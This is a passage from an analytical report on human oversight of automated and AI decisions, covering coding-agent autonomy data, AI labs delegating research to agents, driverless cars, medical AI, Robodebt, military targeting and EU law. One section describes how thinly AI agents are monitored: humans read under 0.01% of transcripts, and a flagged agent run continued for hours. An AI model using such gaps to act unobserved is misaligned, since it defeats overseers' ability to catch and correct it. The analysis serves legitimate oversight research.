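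The other reading is that people become less careful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users give agents much more freedom but do not intervene much more often, leaving about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate for the agent's requests. Neither figure shows whether people were careless, because nobody knows how many of the actions should have been refused. A perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were sound.

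Users' reasons for interrupting an agent suggest that close supervision is fairly rare. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic analysed, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

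Selection could explain part of both trends. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that its default settings push newcomers towards approving each step, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Following the same people over time would remove the selection problem. To find out whether they had become careless, researchers would also need to know what share of the agent's mistakes they caught with step-by-step approval and with automatic approval.

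People can intervene less often without the work getting worse. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the software also changed over those months, so the figures can't show that the work would have been just as good if staff had intervened less earlier.

People were less often involved in complex work. When other companies built agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of the agents' actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Claude Code partly made up for this by deferring to the user. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, and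 Anthropic notes that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic uses this evidence to argue that rules should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells the agent, and its evidence comes largely from software, where a programmer can run tests and undo a bad change. Only 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample appeared irreversible. The argument is much weaker for decisions that nobody can test or undo.

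### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Counting how often users approved the agent's actions would not reveal who made the important decisions.

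This looks like the partnership Licklider expected, with people setting goals and machines doing the routine work. But decisions about execution can matter more than the word "execution" suggests. In Anthropic's experiment with the farming cooperative, choices that could have been taken for details of execution largely determined the final recommendation.

People who knew more about their task delegated more of it. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by the agent and an expert's to about 12, a gap of 140%. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work and the people. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert.

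Experts also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while people with at least intermediate expertise succeeded in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices failed without writing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. These comparisons also adjust for the type of work. However, the classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. The records also don't show whether anyone later used the code.

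### Delegation inside AI companies

The companies that build AI agents are among their heaviest users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) says the purpose of releasing figures on this process is to let the public follow it. The best-known figure is that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

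"Led" here means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at the highest level, where the AI would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with no human involved. Anthropic calculated the shares from its own internal records, including Slack messages. It plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its staff, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

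Other companies publish different measures.

| Company | Measure (2026) | Figure | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude led, August | 26% | Supervised, corrected and approved the work |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes handed over entirely to an agent, September | 11.9% | Checked every change before release |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work per day of human work in its research organisation, November | 5.7 | Set the broad direction of research |

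Anthropic's 26% and Google DeepMind's 11.9% measure delegation differently, so they don't show that Anthropic delegates twice as much. A task on which a person supervises and corrects the agent would still count toward Anthropic's figure but might not count toward Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's figure of 5.7 days of agent work measures effort, not how much the agents produced.

Google DeepMind's figures for code come from *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article about the company's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The share of code changes handed over entirely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to about 12%, and the other 88% or so still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much authority it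 has.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's research from start to finish, based partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. Six weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true if AI took over much of the work while other steps still limited the overall speed, but the interview gives no measurement that would confirm this or rule it out.

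Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human safety reviewers outside the ordinary chain of work read less than 0.01% of what AI agents do. For Anthropic, they derived an estimate from three published figures. An automated monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, these make up one or two in every thousand transcripts, and people read about 50 of them. This implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people read between one in a million and one in two million. For OpenAI, the estimate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' runs.

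These estimates count only dedicated safety review. They leave out other checks, such as an engineer reading an agent's code before accepting it, so they do not show that the rest goes unchecked. Automated systems choose the 50 transcripts that look most serious. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, but reviewers cannot tell from these 50 how common problems are in the millions that nobody reads. A small random sample would give a better estimate.

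Software makes most of the immediate decisions about what agents may do. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, and that a monitor checked each action before it took effect. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. People get involved later and act more slowly. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A person on the loop needs the time and means to stop the system, as well as a warning.

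Competition pushes companies to remove the remaining human steps. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the company's bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If nothing else changed, removing all the waiting would make those sessions about five times as fast. It would also let through mistakes that nobody caught, which would be harder to notice than the gain in speed.

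For now, people still make the largest decisions, which are setting the overall direction of research and choosing whether to train or release a model. But in one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to choose the direction. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to delegate these high-level decisions next. Their report argues for government oversight of that delegation, though its forecast is less certain than its account of current practice.

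Faster progress does not show that the delegated decisions were good. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an independent research group, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell how much. Companies also choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably begin with those that agents do well and people can check easily, so success on these tasks is weak evidence of how well agents would do the tasks that companies have not handed over.

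### Driverless cars

Crash records measure the results of delegation more directly. Driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, make their own driving decisions. They can defer to remote staff by sending them questions, which the staff answer without driving the car.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. By June 2025, the cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury.

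Waymo's staff carried out that research, but the raw crash reports are public and the difference is large. It is harder to compare Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers. People often fail to report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report its own, so the researchers estimated how many human crashes went unreported. They also adjusted for where in each city the cars drove. But Waymo chooses which cities and roads to serve, so the results do not apply to snowstorms or to country roads at night. Until late 2025, its passengers also travelled mostly on ordinary streets and not on motorways.

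The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes involving drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) used insurance claims to account for the age of the cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of its advantage. The claims cannot show how Waymo compares with a sober, rested and careful driver, the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to give up driving. For a city deciding whether to allow the cars, the ordinary mix of drivers is closer to what they would replace, unless passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

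Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison over 96 million miles. The US has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over that distance. A fleet with the same death rate would still have about a 30% chance of recording none. Crashes with injuries are much better evidence, unless the cars have a rare and unusually deadly way of failing.

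Driverless cars that run the same software also share its faults, as do hospitals that all rely on one model. In 2025, Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and the company had to recall its software. But the company can correct every car at once, which nobody can do for human drivers.

### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a large German study in which radiologists used AI voluntarily. Two radiologists read each woman's images, and each could choose a viewer with or without AI support. A woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her readers used the AI-supported viewer. This group included 260,739 of the 463,094 women.

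If radiologists turn to AI more often for doubtful mammograms, the mammograms read with AI will contain more cancers even if the software is useless. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all mammograms look clear and half look doubtful, and that two in 1,000 women with clear images have cancer, compared with ten in 1,000 with doubtful ones. Radiologists use AI for 40% of the clear images and 60% of the doubtful ones, and find every cancer with or without it. They would then find 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.2 without.

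| Group | Share that looks clear | Share that looks doubtful | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read with AI | 40% | 60% | 6.8 |
| Read without AI | 60% | 40% | 5.2 |

The AI appears to raise detection by 31%, although it has had no effect. The opposite choice is equally possible and could hide a real benefit.

Eisemann and colleagues could partly correct for this problem because the software had assessed every mammogram, including those that radiologists read without seeing its output. They adjusted for how suspicious each image was and which radiologists read it. After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and radiologists called women back at about the same rate in both groups. The adjustment can't account for influences on the choice to use AI that the software did not detect, such as a radiologist's worry about a patient's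 history. The randomised MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI, which makes it less likely that selection produced the whole result.

PRAIM's records also suggest how the AI helped. It marked more than half of the images as normal, and its "safety net" warned radiologists when they were about to clear an image it had rated highly suspicious. Warnings that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women. That is most of the gain of one per 1,000, although the second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

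Radiologists also found 20 cancers, about 1% of those found in the AI group, in women whose images the AI had marked as normal. Screening would have missed these cancers if nobody had read those images, as in Vara's newer arrangement. The true number of cancers among women whose images were marked normal may be higher, because radiologists may look less closely at images labelled "normal", and the study did not wait to see which women developed cancer later.

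### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Before the current generation of AI, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) used company records to examine when people should override a formula. *Discretion in Hiring* covers 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs and introduced an online test at different times. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked.

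After a firm introduced the test, new employees stayed in the job about 15% longer. Some managers made exceptions more often than others, for instance by hiring an applicant rated yellow when one rated green was available. The managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which suggests that their exceptions were not based on useful knowledge that the test lacked.

This pattern could arise even if managers judged applicants well. A manager might make more exceptions and also lose employees faster because good workers are scarce in the area or the job is unpleasant. Hoffman and colleagues therefore controlled for location and applicant quality. They also looked at green applicants whom a manager had first passed over and later hired. These people stayed longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them, which is hard to explain if the manager had seen something important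 that the test missed.

The result agrees with Meehl's argument that justified overrides are uncommon. Some overrides may still have been right, because a poor average can hide a few good ones. The main measure was how long employees stayed, and a manager might accept a shorter stay from someone who was excellent at the work. The researchers found no sign of this trade-off in their limited data on output. Firms could check their own managers the same way by recording each override and comparing how the employees turn out.

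### Prescriptions renewed by AI

Utah has delegated a medical decision with legal consequences to AI. Politico's *Artificial intelligence begins prescribing medications in Utah* (2026) describes a pilot in which a system from Doctronic can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state waived some of its rules to allow this. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances such as strong painkillers. The system asks the patient questions, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

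Doctors check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone in that class. This is a reasonable way to find common mistakes, but even if the doctors find no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Continuing to check a random sample would narrow the range.

Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. For prescription renewals, a high agreement rate can mislead because a system that renewed everything might rarely disagree with doctors, just as a program that labels every mammogram normal is usually right. A more useful figure is how often the AI refuses a renewal or refers the patient when a doctor would not renew the prescription.

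The people in the pilot are also a selected group. A doctor has already prescribed the drug to each of them, and the cases the AI refers elsewhere no longer count as its own decisions. A low rate of harm would therefore support delegating renewals, but would provide almost no evidence about whether to let an AI prescribe a drug for the first time. A fair evaluation would also count patients who stop taking a medicine because they can't get an appointment, since their alternative to an AI's decision may be a long wait or no decision.

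### Do people lose the skill?

Some direct medical evidence now supports Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI to find bowel polyps at the end of 2021. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

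The usual measure of a doctor's skill here is the share of patients in whom they find an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

| Examinations | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall seen in examinations without AI is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since its confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less attentive without it.

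Critics replied that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, who studies AI in medicine at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The bottom row of the table supports the critics' view. Randomised trials generally find that this kind of AI increases detection, yet the doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had found alone a few months earlier. A heavier workload or healthier patients could have lowered both later figures. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, so a lapse of attention is more plausible, and it could be easier to reverse.

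The study had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months, so it is unclear whether detection fell there too. The result is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but not strong evidence of lasting skill loss.

Beginners face a different risk, because they may never learn the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the AI to explain ideas tended to score better than those who had it write the code. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who sought explanations may already have been keener to learn.

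## Accidents and wrongful decisions, and the laws that require human oversight

Field trials and usage records contain few disasters, so most of the detailed evidence about how oversight fails comes from investigations of individual cases. Investigators can often establish what an operator saw, how much time they had and who ignored a warning, but not how often such failures happen, because nobody holds an inquiry into decisions that went well. Ten wrongful arrests based on face recognition would be much more alarming if police had run 1,000 searches than if they had run ten million, but the files on those arrests wouldn't show how many searches there had been.

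### Debts that nobody checked

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. The government had long compared the income people declared with their tax records. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. From September 2016, an online system raised debts without the officers. Information Age reports that the government removed people from the process to raise as many debts in a week as it previously had in a year.

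Robodebt used fixed rules and was not technically AI, as a lawyer notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The system averaged a person's yearly income across every fortnight and compared that average with the benefits they had received each fortnight. Suppose a student claims benefits for six months while earning nothing, then earns A$26,000 in a six-month job. The system would assume the student earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and bill them for benefits they had been entitled to.

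The commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people of them (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). It also found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. The government eventually reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims at about A$1.73 billion against some 433,000 people.

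Human checks had limited the damage from a bad rule. An officer who looked at the student's file could have asked for payslips and seen that the debt was false. But officers whose managers had told them to apply the averaging rule would have produced the same unlawful debts more slowly. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would not be lawful, so the scheme also needed someone with the power to stop the rule. The commission recommended telling people when a decision about them is automated and how to challenge it, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

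### A driver with nothing to do

People assigned to monitor an automated system don't always watch it. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found in 2019 that the operator had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, mostly at her phone.

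The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

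Uber accepted these gaps in the software because it had an operator to deal with emergencies, but the car usually drove itself without trouble, so she seldom had to intervene. Bainbridge's warning about the difficulty of watching for rare events applies here, although this operator was making little effort to watch.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It blamed the operator's inattention for the crash but also criticised Uber, which had recently cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The company recorded its operators on video but rarely looked at the recordings, so it missed an easy way to discover that its main safeguard was not working.

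### One minute to decide

Even an attentive person needs time to judge whether a system is right. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the plane as a missile diving towards the battery. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The crew had trained to recognise threats but had little practice at spotting false alarms, and they had no direct link to a headquarters that might have corrected them. The board thought that the system would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was changing.

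Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust it. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification could lead to deaths.

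People are sometimes right to distrust an alarm. On 26 September 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American nuclear missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warning. In later interviews, Petrov said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

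Some invented figures illustrate his reasoning. Suppose that a nuclear attack happens on one night in 100,000, that the satellites always detect it, and that they also give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights, they would give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. The small number of missiles and the lack of radar confirmation would reduce that chance further.

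Petrov had a few minutes, an independent source of evidence and an understanding of how the enemy would behave. The Patriot crew had less time and no second source, and believed that the missile was coming at them. These conditions probably explain the different outcomes more than anyone's character does.

Petrov's story is weaker evidence than the other cases because it rests largely on what he said years later. He passed on warnings but did not control any missiles, so nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have attacked if he had confirmed the alarm. He is also famous because he was right. An officer who thought the same way could dismiss a real warning, which would be a terrible mistake, and we can't tell from one success whether such officers are more likely to be right or wrong.

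### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab, reportedly killing more than 150 people, including about 120 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. A US analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

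US planners used Maven, a Palantir software system that combines intelligence and helps staff prepare targets. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take them hours. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people worked in parallel and had prepared targets in advance. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

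Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that the software failed, and that the company is not responsible for the accuracy of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, those staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

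A final approver who spent an hour on the target might have made the same mistake if they had consulted only the targeting database, which listed a military site there. The person's errors and the software's were almost perfectly correlated because both came from the same outdated record. A recent satellite photograph could have provided an independent check, as the radar did for Petrov.

All these articles retell a single Bloomberg report based on anonymous officials, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. By 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI chose to attack the school. The head of Central Command says people kept final authority over what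 to attack. It is unclear who reviewed this target, for how long, and what they saw. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House rejected the criticism. The finding does not establish how much the AI contributed to the attack.

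### Talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

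The debate mostly concerns weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. If people approved the Minab target, as the US military says, rules limited to such weapons would not have covered the strike. They would also miss many future cases in which software prepares the targets and a person approves them in a hurry. To cover those cases, the rules would have to address the conditions under which people approve targets, such as how much time they have and what evidence they must consult.

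### When a score counts as a decision

EU law has already had to address decisions that people make in name only. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

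Taken literally, the word "solely" would let a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had its first chance to interpret the article in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had worked out her score, it described the method only in broad terms and said that the lenders made the decisions.

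The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) records that the referring German court saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision to OQ, because it had not made one. The lender would have to give her an explanation but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The CJEU closed the gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, according to the National Law Review. It left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. In Aghion and Tirole's terms for organisations, the court looked beyond the lender's formal authority to the agency's real authority.

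The judgment does not specify how much influence is enough. A high rate of agreement between a lender's decisions and the scores does not measure influence, because the lender might have made the same decisions without the scores. A better test would be to withhold the scores from loan officers in a random sample of applications and compare those decisions with the rest. When researchers ran this kind of test with judges in Dane County, seeing the risk score raised agreement with its recommendations by only six percentage points, although overall agreement was high.

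The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the change and reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped it.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education, asylum and criminal justice, as well as safety components of regulated products. The Commission has estimated that they make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. The Act does not cover military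 systems.

Article 14 requires human oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a human in the loop for every decision, so a person who watches and can intervene may be enough. But for some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

None of this applies yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, if a type of system was already on the market, a company can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements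 as long as its design does not change significantly. Vara's mammogram triage, certified in September 2026, may therefore not have to comply with Article 14 for some time.

Under the same regulation, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient understanding of AI; they only have to take measures to support it. This change probably matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

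The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, a psychological bias that laws do not usually name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls explicitly only on the provider, who controls the design and the instructions. The deployer controls many of the causes of the bias, such as workload, time pressure and tiredness. For example, a hospital that gives a radiologist twice as many scans per hour may do more harm than a badly designed screen. However, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 can be read as making deployers responsible for the causes they control.

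Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning. Experiments give little reason to expect a warning to help much. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had taken a course on judging AI output critically still scored worse when the AI's advice contained errors. Because Article 14 says that oversight must be effective, Laux and Ruschemeier would read it as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias.

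Proving a violation in court would be hard. One wrong decision isn't enough to establish that an overseer follows the machine too readily, and courts may have no agreed right answers to compare a set of decisions with. For example, a recruitment tool might invite four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below an 80% threshold that the provider might use to define fairness. An overseer could still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's threshold. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of overreliance such as decisions made within seconds.

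A company that fears accusations of automation bias could also encourage its overseers to reject the AI's output too often. The law does not explicitly address this error, which can be just as harmful as automation bias. In the knee MRI data, radiologists wrongly overrode the AI far more often than they wrongly followed it.

### Do the rules assume too much?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that laws requiring human oversight assume an ability to oversee algorithms that most people lack. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict or regulate decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, and Green notes the same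 vagueness in calls for meaningful human control of weapons.

Research suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police who checked matches from live face recognition judged them correct about three times as often as they were. US judges often departed from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores supported release. Explanations often made people trust wrong answers more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. A right to human review after the decision helps only those who know about it and can wait for the outcome.

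Green's other objection is that oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to be trusted if it does. He thinks officials should improve or abandon any algorithm they would not use without a person to correct it.

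The rules can also shift blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a "horrible investigation". Similarly, after the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly responsible, but she had not designed the one-second delay or decided that one operator was enough.

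The evidence of human failure is less uniform than Green's argument suggests. He acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In three of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues compared, the final decisions were better than either the clinician's or the AI's alone. Dane County's judges were more lenient than the risk score. People can oversee some systems well, but legislators can't assume this of a given system.

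Oversight does not have to leave the operator with the blame either. The AI Act puts its duties on providers and deployers, and a company that gives its overseers too little time or authority could itself be breaking the law. Some people would keep a human decision-maker even if this did not improve accuracy, to avoid a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harmful decision. Green's argument weakens this reason for keeping a human when the overseer has no real control, because punishing someone for a failure they could not prevent does not hold anyone responsible for causing it.

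### Requiring proof that oversight works

Green wants to keep humans involved rather than let algorithms decide everything. He proposes requiring government agencies to justify a system in writing before using it for important decisions. He would ban some uses, such as face recognition by the police. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision requires judgment about an individual's circumstances.

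| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | People alone |
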